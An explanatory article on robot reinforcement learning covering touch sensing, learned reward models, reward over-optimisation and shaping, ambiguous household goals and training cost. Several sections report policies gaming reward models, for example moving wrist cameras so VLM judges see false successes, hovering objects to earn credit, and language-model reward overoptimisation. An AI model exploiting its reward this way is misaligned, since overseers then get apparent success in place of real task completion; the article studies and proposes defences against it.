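A policy needs touch when it must act before the effects become visible. Suppose a gripper picks up two layers of cloth instead of one in 30% of attempts, and the camera image is identical in both cases. A policy that carries on regardless will fail in those attempts even with a perfect reward model, which can only score what the policy does with the information it has. RL might still learn to reveal the second layer, for example by lifting the cloth and shaking it. The robot that learned to wiggle an Ethernet connector found a similar workaround for a different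 problem.

Collecting the missing data is slow and expensive. Brooks singles out a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT with a robot hand attached about 10 cm from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records touch through its own sensors, while the wearer feels some of the force at their joints. Touch sensors are still delicate and far behind cameras, according to Scientific American's interview with Holson. The best hands from Sharpa, which ChinaTalk calls the clear leader in dexterous hands, cost $50,000 each.

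Simulation can partly make up for the shortage, because a simulator can report the force at every contact. Stanford CS224R cites FALCON, a controller for humanoids that walk while handling objects. During training, its value function receives the force on the robot's hands, but the policy receives only recent readings from the robot's own body. The finished robot therefore doesn't need a force sensor. It can still react to a push, because the push moves its joints away from their commanded positions. However, contact forces are among the things simulators get wrong most often.

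A reward model needs touch less than a policy does, because many outcomes eventually become visible. Video can show whether a key has turned, and an object held too weakly usually falls. Touch would help most with progress rewards, by detecting a weak grip before the object falls, and with results that stay hidden, such as a connector that looks seated but hasn't clicked. But a reward model that takes touch as input would have little pretraining to build on. Robometer lost almost all its ability to rank attempts without its pretrained VLM, and no comparable model exists for touch. It might be easier to fit touch sensors to a few laboratory robots, use them to label hidden failures, and train an ordinary video reward model on the labels.

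Figure, one of the humanoid companies Brooks criticised for relying on video, is in effect paying to test his argument. 机器之心 reports that by late August 2026 people in 108 countries had sent Figure more than 16 million videos of everyday tasks, and that the company plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year. If robots trained on such video came to light matches as quickly and reliably as a person with working fingertips, Brooks would be wrong. Another good test would be a task from the harder second set in Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, in which a robot has to help a person carry a coffee table through a door. People do this largely by feeling which way the other end is moving.

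A fair comparison would train two policies on the same robot with the same number of attempts, one with touch readings and one without, on tasks where the camera can't see the contact. If the readings made no difference to success or speed, poor touch sensing would not be what limits the policies. The same comparison between two reward models would show whether touch also improves their scoring.

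## Does a learned reward hold up when a policy is trained to maximise it?

Better sensors would reduce a reward model's mistakes, but some would remain, and RL makes them more common. When an attempt gets an undeserved high score, training makes similar attempts more likely. Accuracy on an old policy's recordings doesn't account for this increase, so it can overstate how useful a reward model will be for training a new policy.

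### How many rewards are deserved

Suppose a reward model rewards 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. If the base policy succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 950 failures, and the model rewards 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures. Only 32% of the rewarded attempts are successes. If the base policy succeeds half the time, the model is just as accurate, but it rewards 450 successes and 50 failures, so 90% of the rewarded attempts are successes.

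Even when only 32% of rewarded attempts are successes, the policy can still improve if the reward model's mistakes are random, because a success is nine times as likely as a failure to earn a reward. In a simple form of training where the policy copies only its rewarded attempts, each round multiplies the odds of success by nine. The weak policy's success rate rises from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%.

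Mistakes that always reward the same behaviour are much worse. Suppose the robot has to put a toy on a towel, and the reward model passes every attempt that ends with the robot holding the toy above the towel, but rejects all other failures. If one in ten failures in the first recordings ends this way, the model still passes 10% of failures, so its accuracy on those recordings is unchanged. But the robot now earns a reward every time it holds the toy above the towel, and only 90% of the time when it puts the toy on the towel.

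| Rounds of copying | From 5%, random mistakes | From 5%, hovering passes | From 50%, random mistakes | From 50%, hovering passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 30% | 99% | 89% |
| 3 | 97% | 28% | over 99% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99% | 16% | over 99% | 78% |

When the learned reward counts hovering as success, both policies improve in the first round and then slowly get worse. The stronger policy still ends up far better than it began, because it seldom hovered before training. The weaker one hovered about twice as often as it succeeded, and training at first preserves that ratio and then worsens it. A decent reward model therefore helps most when the base policy is already decent, and training for too long can undo part of the gain.

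### Policies that found the mistakes

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly harsh test of this kind in *SOLE-R1*. They trained robots on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, starting from random movements. The policies had no demonstrations or success labels, so they learned only from the reward model's score. Their reward model, also called SOLE-R1, is a VLM that describes what has changed in the video and then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

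Policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with specialised reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward, had almost no success outside Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks.

The team also compared the highest progress each model predicted during an attempt with the highest true reward. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, many policies earned high predicted progress while true success stayed near zero. When SOLE-R1 failed, both numbers were usually low, which means its reward was too flat or noisy to learn from but the policy hadn't fooled it. Schroeder and colleagues then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause:

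| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Misjudged a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked nearly right | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Each method's sample is small, but the difference in the first row is large. The general-purpose models sometimes classified a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as grasping it. The policies learned to move the camera or the objects into positions that produced these errors. A camera on the robot's wrist is especially easy to exploit, because the policy controls where it points.

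SOLE-R1's training data included simulated demonstrations to which the team had added random movements, so that they showed real mistakes and recoveries. When the team removed these demonstrations and kept only ones with some sections played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Rewound videos had helped Robometer rank recorded attempts, but this result suggests that they aren't enough to protect a reward model once a policy trains against it.

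The 40-task test is weaker evidence about robots that start with a good VLA. A policy that moves at random almost never succeeds, so nearly every reward it receives is undeserved. Robometer did badly under those conditions but worked well on a real robot when training started from π0. The two results are compatible because the base policy's success rate matters so much. The real-robot results in *SOLE-R1* also come from a single training run per task.

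*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar failure in a nut-assembly task. The only reward was a VLM's prediction, which rose during training even though the policy never completed the task.

On real robots that start from a trained policy, the documented failures are milder. Lee and colleagues' appendix gives two more descriptions that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 generated for attempts it misjudged. The description of the toy monkey left hovering ended with the monkey on the towel, a mistake that rewards a failure. The description of the drawer the robot had opened ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle, which fails to credit a success. The policy trained with these scores still got better at opening the drawer, so the mistakes limited the improvement without preventing it. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward reinforced picking up the wrong object, a clearer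 case of a mistaken reward leading a policy to repeat the behaviour that earned it.

### The same problem in language models

Researchers had already measured this effect in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. For a method that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the stand-in's score roughly followed

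$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes take over. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and by $d=\alpha/\beta$ the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline.

A later theoretical paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), shows that a reward model with low enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic test sets on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a bad policy. A benchmark score can't rule this out, because how low the error must be depends on which situations the test covers.

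*CriticHack* (2026) extends this research to robots by studying visual rewards under policy optimisation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which VLMs give the same attempt contradictory rewards when the wording of the instruction changes. It also notes that reward models for language remain vulnerable to reward hacking.

The main evidence that a learned reward does hold up is the correlation Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policies trained with it. They trained each policy until it stopped improving, so over-optimisation had some chance to appear. However, DSRL restricts the policy to movements the base policy can already produce, which probably left fewer of the reward model's mistakes for it to exploit.

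### The progress trap

A policy can exploit even a perfectly accurate progress model if the developer turns progress into reward in the wrong way. Suppose the reward at each step equals the current progress, from 0 to 1, and the attempt ends when the robot finishes. Staying at 0.9 for 100 steps earns a total of 90, while finishing in 10 steps earns at most 10, so the policy learns not to finish.

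Basing the reward on the change in progress removes this incentive. A robot that goes from 0 to 0.9 receives a total of 0.9, however long it stays there, and one that finishes receives 1.

The trap also depends on the attempt ending at success. If every attempt lasted 100 steps, a robot that finished in 10 would earn 1 for each of the remaining 90, plus whatever it earned on the way, which is more than it would earn by hovering. This may be why Schroeder and colleagues found that using SOLE-R1's current progress estimate as the reward was sufficient. Their policies received no success signal during training, so attempts presumably continued after the robot had finished.

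Discounting brings back part of the problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that when each step pays the change in progress $\Phi$, the total discounted reward over a very long attempt is

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The first term depends only on the starting situation $s_0$. The rest is a weighted average of the progress at each later step, so the policy gains by reaching high progress early and staying there. They call the result a "semantic trap".

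Finishing still pays more than hovering if the robot is sure to succeed, because it earns the last bit of progress. The trap appears when finishing is risky. Suppose a robot is holding a plug at progress 0.9, and a push has an even chance of inserting it or knocking it back to 0.3. After a failed push, the robot needs 100 steps to return steadily to 0.9. With $\gamma=0.99$, the failure costs 0.60 at once, and the recovery is worth only 0.38 because it comes later. The push is then worth, on average,

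$$0.5\times 0.10+0.5\times(-0.60+0.38)=-0.06$$

The policy holds still because doing so earns a reward of 0, even though a robot that kept trying would almost certainly insert the plug eventually.

### A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Tan and colleagues base their solution on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. It concerns *potential-based shaping*, which adds the following amount to the reward at each step:

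$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the situation. The theorem is that adding $F$ to a reward never changes which policy is best. This holds because the discounted terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second subtracts the same amount, and so on until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. No policy can change the starting situation, so all policies lose the same amount.

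The formula differs from the plain change in progress only by the factor $\gamma$, but that factor penalises waiting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the robot loses 0.009 in reward for each step it holds a plug at 0.9 progress. The shaping still gives the robot early feedback about which movements help, so it can learn faster without being drawn to a different goal.

The cancellation is incomplete because real attempts end. After $T$ steps, a remainder of $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ is left, and the policy can influence it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a time limit stops the robot after 100 steps in a state where $\Phi = 0.9$, the remainder is about 0.33. Developers can remove this remainder by setting $\Phi$ to zero once an attempt is over.

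In Robo-Dopamine, $\Phi$ comes from a VLM called the General Reward Model, trained on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model compares images from before and after a movement and estimates what share of the remaining task the robot has completed. If progress is at 0.6, an estimate of 0.5 raises it to 0.8. If the robot has gone backwards, the model estimates what share of its earlier progress the robot has lost. Using shares keeps total progress between 0 and 1 even when individual estimates are wrong.

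The full reward is $F$ plus 1 for success. The table compares it with a reward for success only. The numbers in brackets are how many attempts each method needed to reach 80% of its final success rate.

| Training | Simulation, 10 tasks | Real robot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% |
| RL with a success reward | 79.9% (560) | 68.0% (183) |
| RL with Robo-Dopamine's reward | 81.0% (395) | 95.2% (150) |

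In simulation, the shaped reward made learning faster but hardly changed the final result, as one would expect from the theorem. The gap on real robots is harder to attribute to the reward, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms.

The clearest evidence that the form of the reward matters comes from Tan and colleagues, who removed parts of their system and tested it on three real tasks. When they removed the reward shaping, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots tended to reach a nearly finished state and stay there.

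The theorem protects only against errors that shaping would introduce. Robo-Dopamine also gets its success reward from the General Reward Model, counting a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model estimates progress at 0.96 when the toy is hovering above a towel, the best policy under this reward is to keep it there, with or without shaping.

### Staying close to the base policy

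Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a policy has to choose among a few behaviours with average rewards $r(a)$, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. In the towel example, with $\lambda=0.2$, the policy that started at 50% reaches 85% success, and the one that started at 5% reaches 23% and hovers 72% of the time. The penalty keeps the ratio of successes to hovering close to what it was in the base policy. This is good protection for a policy that rarely hovered, but it can't rescue one that hovered more often than it succeeded. Gao and colleagues found that, in their language-model experiments, such a penalty worked about as well as stopping training early.

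DSRL applies a similar restriction on real robots, and Lee and colleagues used it successfully with RoboReward's scores. But they didn't train a less restricted policy on the same scores, so their experiment can't show whether the restriction prevented reward hacking. Xu and colleagues' results with their penalty can't show this either, because people judged the outcomes and no faulty reward model was involved.

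### Retraining the reward model on new failures

Training against a reward model is an efficient way to find its mistakes. In the towel example, after one round of training from the weak policy, 68% of the rewarded attempts show a hovering toy. A person who labelled 100 of these rewarded attempts would produce about 68 examples for correcting that mistake.

Google's twelve-task project and SARM2 both used versions of this remedy, but neither measured how much reward hacking the new labels alone prevented. Robo-Dopamine tested a related step, fitting the reward model to each new task with one human demonstration. Without that step, success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, partly because the model rewarded some bad movements and penalised some good ones. A demonstration shows only success, though, so it's a weaker correction than labelled failures.

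### More cameras and more than one estimate

A second camera can show what the first one misses. Tan and colleagues tested their reward model on 180 recordings of robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. It classified 83.9% of the outcomes correctly with one camera view and 92.8% with several. They did not report whether policies trained with several views exploit the model less than policies trained with one.

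They did test whether several estimates of progress work better than one. Their system averages three estimates: one built up step by step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. Using only one of the three lowered success on the real tasks by 15.0 to 22.5 percentage points. They also propose giving less weight to a change in progress when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree, since disagreement often means the scene is unfamiliar. But both estimates come from the same model, so both may be wrong in the same way.

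Ensembles, which combine several separately trained reward models, have a similar limit. If five models each scored a certain kind of failure as a success 10% of the time, independently, all five would do so together once in 100,000 attempts. But models that share a pretrained VLM and the same training videos won't be independent, and may all score the hovering toy as a success. None of the robot experiments described so far compares one reward model with an ensemble, so it is unknown how much ensembles help robots.

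### Spot checks by people

A person who is already resetting the scene can check some of the rewards with little extra work. Checking recent attempts that earned a high score is most efficient, because training reinforces them. If a fraction $f$ of these attempts are really failures, the chance of finding none in $n$ random checks is $(1-f)^n$. When 10% are failures, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the weak policy's first round, where 68% are failures, three checks are enough.

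The checks have to continue throughout training, because a policy may find a new mistake at any point. They also catch only the errors a person can see. Zhang and colleagues warn that sparse human checks can miss systematic labelling errors, and someone who glances at the front of a folded shirt will miss the same bunched-up cloth that the camera misses.

People do this kind of checking whenever they test a finished policy, which is how they found the failures in these experiments. Doing it during training would let a developer stop, or retrain the reward model, as soon as predicted success keeps rising but real success doesn't. RECAP goes further by having people judge the outcome of every attempt, but this requires the human labelling that a reward model was meant to reduce.

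## Can a reward model judge tasks with no single right outcome?

A toy hovering above a towel is plainly not on the towel, so a person can catch a reward model that scores it as a success. Many household jobs don't allow such a clear verdict, for at least four reasons:

| Source of the ambiguity | Household example |
|---|---|
| The instruction leaves the goal open | "Tidy the table", where someone has left a half-finished jigsaw |
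| People differ on what counts as good | One person wants T-shirts folded flat, another wants them rolled |
| The camera can't show the deciding fact | A jar has its lid on, but the lid may be loose |
| The same image means different things at different times | A robot loading two mugs into a dishwasher is holding a mug, which could be the first or the second |

The reward model lacks the standard this household would apply to the jigsaw and the T-shirts, and no amount of video from other homes contains it. The standard for the lid and the mugs is clear, but the model lacks evidence.

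### Instructions that leave the goal open

Most progress reward models take the goal as a written instruction. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that language can leave out the physical details of progress, especially on longer tasks. A goal image supplies those details, but when the task is to tidy a table, it shows only one acceptable arrangement. A model that compares the scene with the image may give lower scores to other arrangements that the owner would like just as well.

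Researchers usually test whether a reward model uses the instruction by changing it. Liang and colleagues paired each video in an unfamiliar set with every instruction in the set, so only one pairing per video was correct. Robometer concentrated its rewards on the correct pairings more than the other models did. A model could do well on this test and on ROBORMBENCH's reworded instructions but still be unable to score "tidy the table" sensibly, because neither tests how a model handles an instruction with several reasonable interpretations.

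One remedy is to give the reward model a rubric, a written list of what to check. *FLORA* (2026) uses rubrics that list the steps of a task in order. Each step has a maximum score and two to five labelled levels, and the maximum scores add up to 1. The reward model receives the rubric, the instruction and the videos, and learns from grades people gave using the same levels.

Suppose a robot puts a mug in the sink, stacks the newspapers and leaves the jigsaw alone. One household's rubric might give 0.4 for the mug, 0.3 for the newspapers and 0.3 for boxing the jigsaw, so the attempt scores 0.7. Another household's might give the last 0.3 for leaving the jigsaw untouched, so the same attempt scores 1. In principle, a reward model that has learned to apply rubrics can score attempts for both households without new training.

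However, a rubric covers only what its author thought of. Neither household's rubric mentions crumbs, so a robot that sweeps them onto the floor loses no points, and RL may well find such gaps. A robot could avoid some of them by asking questions like "Should I move the jigsaw?", which take a few seconds to answer, and the answers can be added to the rubric.

A rubric doesn't always give a reward model much guidance. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), where robots practise inside a video model, the rubric for the judging model gives 1 if the instruction was completed and 0 if it wasn't. It doesn't define what counts as tidy for an instruction like "tidy the table". *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) has a more detailed rubric for judging generated robot videos, but half of its ten points are for realism, such as smooth video and natural contact, and the other half are for following the instruction and finishing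 the task.

*$R^3$* (2026) uses rubrics to train the higher-level model that gives a robot its next instruction. A VLM judge rewards the model when its proposed instruction agrees with the recorded one and its reasoning explains the choice. This needs no robot practice, but it treats the recorded instruction as the right answer. If the person in the recording moved the newspapers first, the model may get a lower reward for starting with the mug, even though the order doesn't matter.

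Work on language and vision-language models suggests how to write rubrics with less human effort. *AutoRubric* (2025) collects several correct solutions to a problem, extracts the steps they have in common, and rewards new solutions by the share of those steps they contain. This suits tasks with many acceptable outcomes because it keeps what good solutions share and ignores where they differ. But it requires a way to recognise correct solutions, and tidying a table has no known answer to check against, as a reasoning problem can.

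*V-Rubrics* (2026) has a judge score each criterion separately and, in one version, point to the sentence in the answer that supports its decision. Training then assigns the credit to that sentence. A judge scoring a robot could likewise point to the second when the mug went into the sink, which would help with credit assignment and make the score easier to check.

### The T-shirt with its collar up

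The best evidence that RL can meet a demanding standard, once someone has stated it, is a shirt-folding test by Amin and colleagues. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up, and they started each attempt with the shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, without operator corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

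A yes-or-no reward was enough to teach a detail that might sound like a matter of taste, but a person had to decide that the collar mattered, and people scored the attempts. The task was also easier than a household robot's would be, because every attempt began with the same known difficulty.

The experiment didn't test whether a reward model could have replaced the people. One might have, since the collar is visible when it faces up and the criterion fits in one sentence. Changing the standard would also take fairly little work at first. At ten seconds each, a person could rescore all 1,200 recordings for a different fold in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Making the recordings took up to 67 hours of robot time, if the usual 200-second limit applied. But rescoring helps only if some of the old attempts meet the new standard, so the robot couldn't learn to roll a shirt by rescoring recordings in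 which every shirt is flat.

### People who want different things

Comparisons between attempts seem well suited to matters of taste, because people can choose the fold they prefer without explaining why. Problems arise when a developer combines many people's choices. Suppose 60% of households always prefer their T-shirts folded flat and 40% always prefer them rolled. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons with the usual preference formula scores the flat fold about 0.4 higher. RL then produces a policy that always folds flat, so 40% of households get the wrong result every time.

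The formula would give the same scores if nobody cared much and each person chose the flat fold six times in ten. It treats firm disagreement and indifference alike, although a separate policy for each group would help only where people firmly disagree. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the result of preference learning may depend on whether one consistent score can represent the preferences.

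*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups people with similar tastes. Users mark behaviour as good or bad, and the method alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting one reward model to each group. It then trains one policy per group. The developer chooses the number of groups, so a company could offer three styles of folding without training a separate policy for every customer.

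A few labels may be enough to place a new user. Say a household marks five folds, and the first group's reward model gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9, while the second group's model gives each a probability of 0.4. If the groups are equally large, the household belongs to the first with probability

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5+0.4^5}\approx 0.98$$

The calculation assumes that the household belongs to one of the two groups. It would still place a household with unusual tastes in the nearer group.

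Robometer also learns from preferences, but not personal ones. In each training pair, Liang and colleagues prefer the video that better completes the task, so they never prefer one of two equally complete folds for its style. The model's ability to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts is useful, but people mostly agree on how to rank those.

Some personal differences don't require a new reward. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) uses visual prompts to direct a VLA to a user's belongings that were not in its training data. Once the prompt identifies the cup, success is as easy to judge as with any other cup. Preferences about how to do a job are harder to handle with visual prompts. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for personal preferences in manipulation, such as *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026).

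### Facts the camera can't show

If a loose lid and a tight one look identical, a reward model that sees only the final image can at best estimate how often such lids are tight. Suppose it correctly outputs 0.6. The robot then earns 0.6 whether or not it tightens the lid, so the reward can't teach it to do so. If each step is also penalized, as in RECAP, the policy learns to skip the tightening to save time. A model that scores the whole video might reward the twisting motion instead, and the policy could then learn to twist without gripping.

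Reward models therefore need a way to output "cannot tell". *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on 3,325 images from robot tasks. (Jianshu Zhang led both this work and the survey.) Each model received a demonstration, either as pictures or as written steps, and one image from partway through an attempt. It had to estimate progress from 0 to 100%, or output "N/A" if the image didn't fit the demonstration.

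Most of the models gave a progress score even when they should have output "N/A". ProgressLM, a small VLM that the team trained for this purpose, was much better at declining. But a model can also decline too often. The table shows how often four of the models wrongly output "N/A" for images that did fit:

| Model | Pictures, same camera angle | Pictures, different angle | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
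| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.5% | 51.3% | 43.1% |
| ProgressLM 3B | 0.1% | 11.7% | 5.6% |

InternVL3.5 38B, an open VLM, was relatively good at spotting images that didn't fit, but it also declined half the answerable questions when the camera moved. ProgressLM had the same fault to a lesser degree. Asking a model to reason first often helped it decline correctly, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a smaller model, wrongly declined 52% of the answerable questions with picture demonstrations when it reasoned first, compared with 28% when it didn't.

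These tests are still quite different from the jar example. To make a question unanswerable, Zhang, Qian and colleagues replaced the object named in the written steps, or edited the image to recolour, replace, hide or remove the key object. A person can see that a blue block has turned white or disappeared, but a loose lid can look just like a tight one, so declining to judge it requires knowing that tightness isn't visible. The survey's list of reasons for declining is broader and includes blocked views, missing history and vague goals.

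Developers also have to decide what reward to give when the model answers "cannot tell". If they discard those attempts, a policy that fails can avoid a low score by blocking the camera. If they give 0, a robot that tightens the lid properly gets no reward. Sending the attempts to a person avoids both problems, though someone watching the same video may not be able to tell either. If a model declined to judge 10% of 1,200 attempts, a person who needed ten seconds for each could review them in 20 minutes.

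It is often better to make the outcome visible, as Google's grasping robots did in 2018 with their drop test. A robot could end each attempt by lifting the jar by its lid, which would expose a very loose lid but not necessarily one that leaks. Touch sensors could provide some of the same evidence without the extra movement.

### The same image at two different times

The dishwasher example has four steps: pick up a mug, place it, pick up the other and place that. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, a different team, define progress through such a task as

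$$p=100\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is how many are complete, and $f$ is the fraction of the current step's time that has passed. Halfway through picking up the first mug, progress is 12.5%. Halfway through picking up the second, it is 62.5%. If the rack hides the first mug, the two images may be identical. A model that sees only the current image, and meets both cases equally often, minimises its squared error by answering 37.5% each time, which is always wrong by 25 points.

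Video helps if the model receives enough frames. In training, Robometer receives eight from each recording. If these are evenly spaced over a 200-second attempt, they are about 29 seconds apart and might not show the robot placing a mug. According to the survey, longer tasks will probably require an explicit memory of which steps are complete, which remain, and which the robot has undone.

R²VLM, a model built by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, keeps this memory as text. It reads a two- or four-second clip together with its previous notes, then updates the list of completed and remaining steps and estimates progress. Each update uses only four new frames, however long the task has lasted. Mistakes can persist in the notes, so the team trained the model with RL, rewarding it when its latest estimate was more accurate than the one before.

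They also trained it on altered task descriptions that match the start of a video but not the rest. If the instruction becomes "put one mug in the dishwasher and the other on the shelf", a video of both mugs going into the dishwasher earns credit for the first mug and for picking up the second, but not for its final placement, so progress stops at 75%. To score this correctly, the model has to remember what has happened and compare it with the instruction.

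R²VLM achieved the best results so far on its two test sets, one of simulated household tasks and one of real first-person video. Labels were harder to produce for the real video, where volunteers kept only 74% of the automatically generated test examples they checked, compared with 93% for the simulated tasks. Both sets come from expert demonstrations, so they are a weak test of whether the notes stay correct when a robot takes a mug back out or drops it.

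### How many robot tasks are ambiguous?

Few of the tasks in RL experiments on real robots are as open-ended as "tidy the table". Six recent projects cover 18 named tasks. Five of them are RoboReward, Robometer, RECAP, the RL token, and a project on folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. The sixth, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), used Gemini's ratings of recorded demonstrations to train the reward model.

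| What decides success | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where an object ends up | Toy onto towel, bowl onto table, corn into pot and lid on, bowl across a line, banana lifted, drawer opened (in two projects) | 7 |
| Whether a part is fastened or connected | Screw, zip tie, charger, Ethernet cable | 4 |
| Whether a longer job is complete | Espresso, chocolate boxes, clean whiteboard | 3 |
| Whether a fold is good enough | T-shirts and shorts, varied laundry, flat shorts, crumpled shorts | 4 |

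The sample is small and not random, but adding HIL-SERL's computer assembly and Jenga tasks would only increase the share of tasks with a clear result. Only the four folding tasks clearly involve a standard that people might dispute. For the two laundry tasks, Amin and colleagues set the standard in advance by giving their annotators criteria. A camera may not show whether a fastening task succeeded, but a person judged those results. None of the 18 tasks requires a robot to work out what a particular household would want.

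The test sets for reward models also favor tasks with clear progress. Zhang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that progress in their tasks is fairly clear and rarely reverses, and that their findings may not carry over to open-ended tasks with ambiguous goals. The results support the claim that RL can train a robot to a standard somebody has stated and can check, but not the claim that learned rewards already work for ambiguous general tasks. Rubrics could extend RL to many household jobs if reward models apply them accurately and people are willing to write down what they want.

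## Does the improvement carry over to many tasks at a bearable cost?

Even with a reward model that could apply any household's rubric, the robot would still have to practise each job. If practice at one job also improves others, the effort per job falls as more jobs are added. Otherwise, RL produces a separate specialist for each job, and the total effort grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Amin and colleagues took this second approach, tuning each π∗0.6 specialist independently from the same pretrained model.

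### The price of one task

Amin and colleagues' largest practice job was box assembly, which took up to 160 robot-hours for a round of 960 attempts. They don't report how much time people spent on it, so the table uses assumed times of 600 seconds (the full time allowed) for an operator to watch each of the 360 attempts with corrections, 30 seconds for a reset, and 10 seconds to judge the result.

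| Human work in one round | Attempts | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and correcting | 360 | 600 seconds | 60 |
| Resetting the scene | 960 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Judging the outcome | 960 | 10 seconds | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, a perfect reward model would save just under 4% of the human time. That would rise to 19% if judging took a full minute because someone had to check each flap. A reward model would also save a larger share if people had less other work to do. If the robots practised without corrections, as they did with T-shirts and shorts, ten-second judgments would make up 25% of the human time. If resets were also automatic, judging would make up all of it.

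A thousand tasks with two rounds each would take 320,000 robot-hours and about 141,000 human hours, including 5,300 for judging. The human work amounts to roughly 71 years of full-time work, less than three of them spent judging. A hundred robots running around the clock would complete the robot-hours in about 133 days. Training would take another 400,000 hours on H100 processors, at an average of 200 hours a round. At assumed prices of $25 for an hour of human work and $3 for an hour of computing, the human work would cost $3.5 million and the computing $1.2 million.

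These are large sums, but a well-funded robotics company could pay them, even if they turned out to be several times larger. The cost becomes unmanageable only if robots have to practise a task again in every place they do it. A thousand tasks in a thousand homes would then take 71,000 years of full-time work. So whether the cost is bearable depends mostly on how well an improvement made in one place carries over to others.

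### One policy for eight tasks

The largest recent test of RL on several real tasks at once comes from the robot maker Agibot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on eight tasks using 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking shop shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were making Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which usually took three to five minutes each.

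The researchers trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on demonstrations, then applied RL to stored recordings, and finally let the robots practise for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total. Each robot sent its attempts to a central computer, which trained the shared policy and sent back new versions. Operators stepped in when necessary. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise.

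| Training | Restocking tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RECAP, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| RL on stored recordings | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| The same, then four hours of practice | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Averaged over all eight tasks, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues call this a 95% success rate, but on the longer tasks, evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the steps. A score of 0.91 on a six-step task could mean that 91% of attempts were perfect and the rest failed completely, or that 54% of attempts had one failed step and the rest were perfect.

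The comparison with RECAP is also uneven. RECAP had twice as much practice, in two rounds of 60 robot-hours, but it did not have the 188 hours of recordings in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail.

Before this practice, people steered the robots for about 525 hours to record the demonstrations and the deliberate failures. That is 66 hours per task, compared with 7.5 robot-hours of practice. In a longer run, the same number of robots completed 1,604 attempts in eight hours. At that rate, the four hours of practice would have produced about 800 attempts. A person could judge those in a little over two hours, at ten seconds each.

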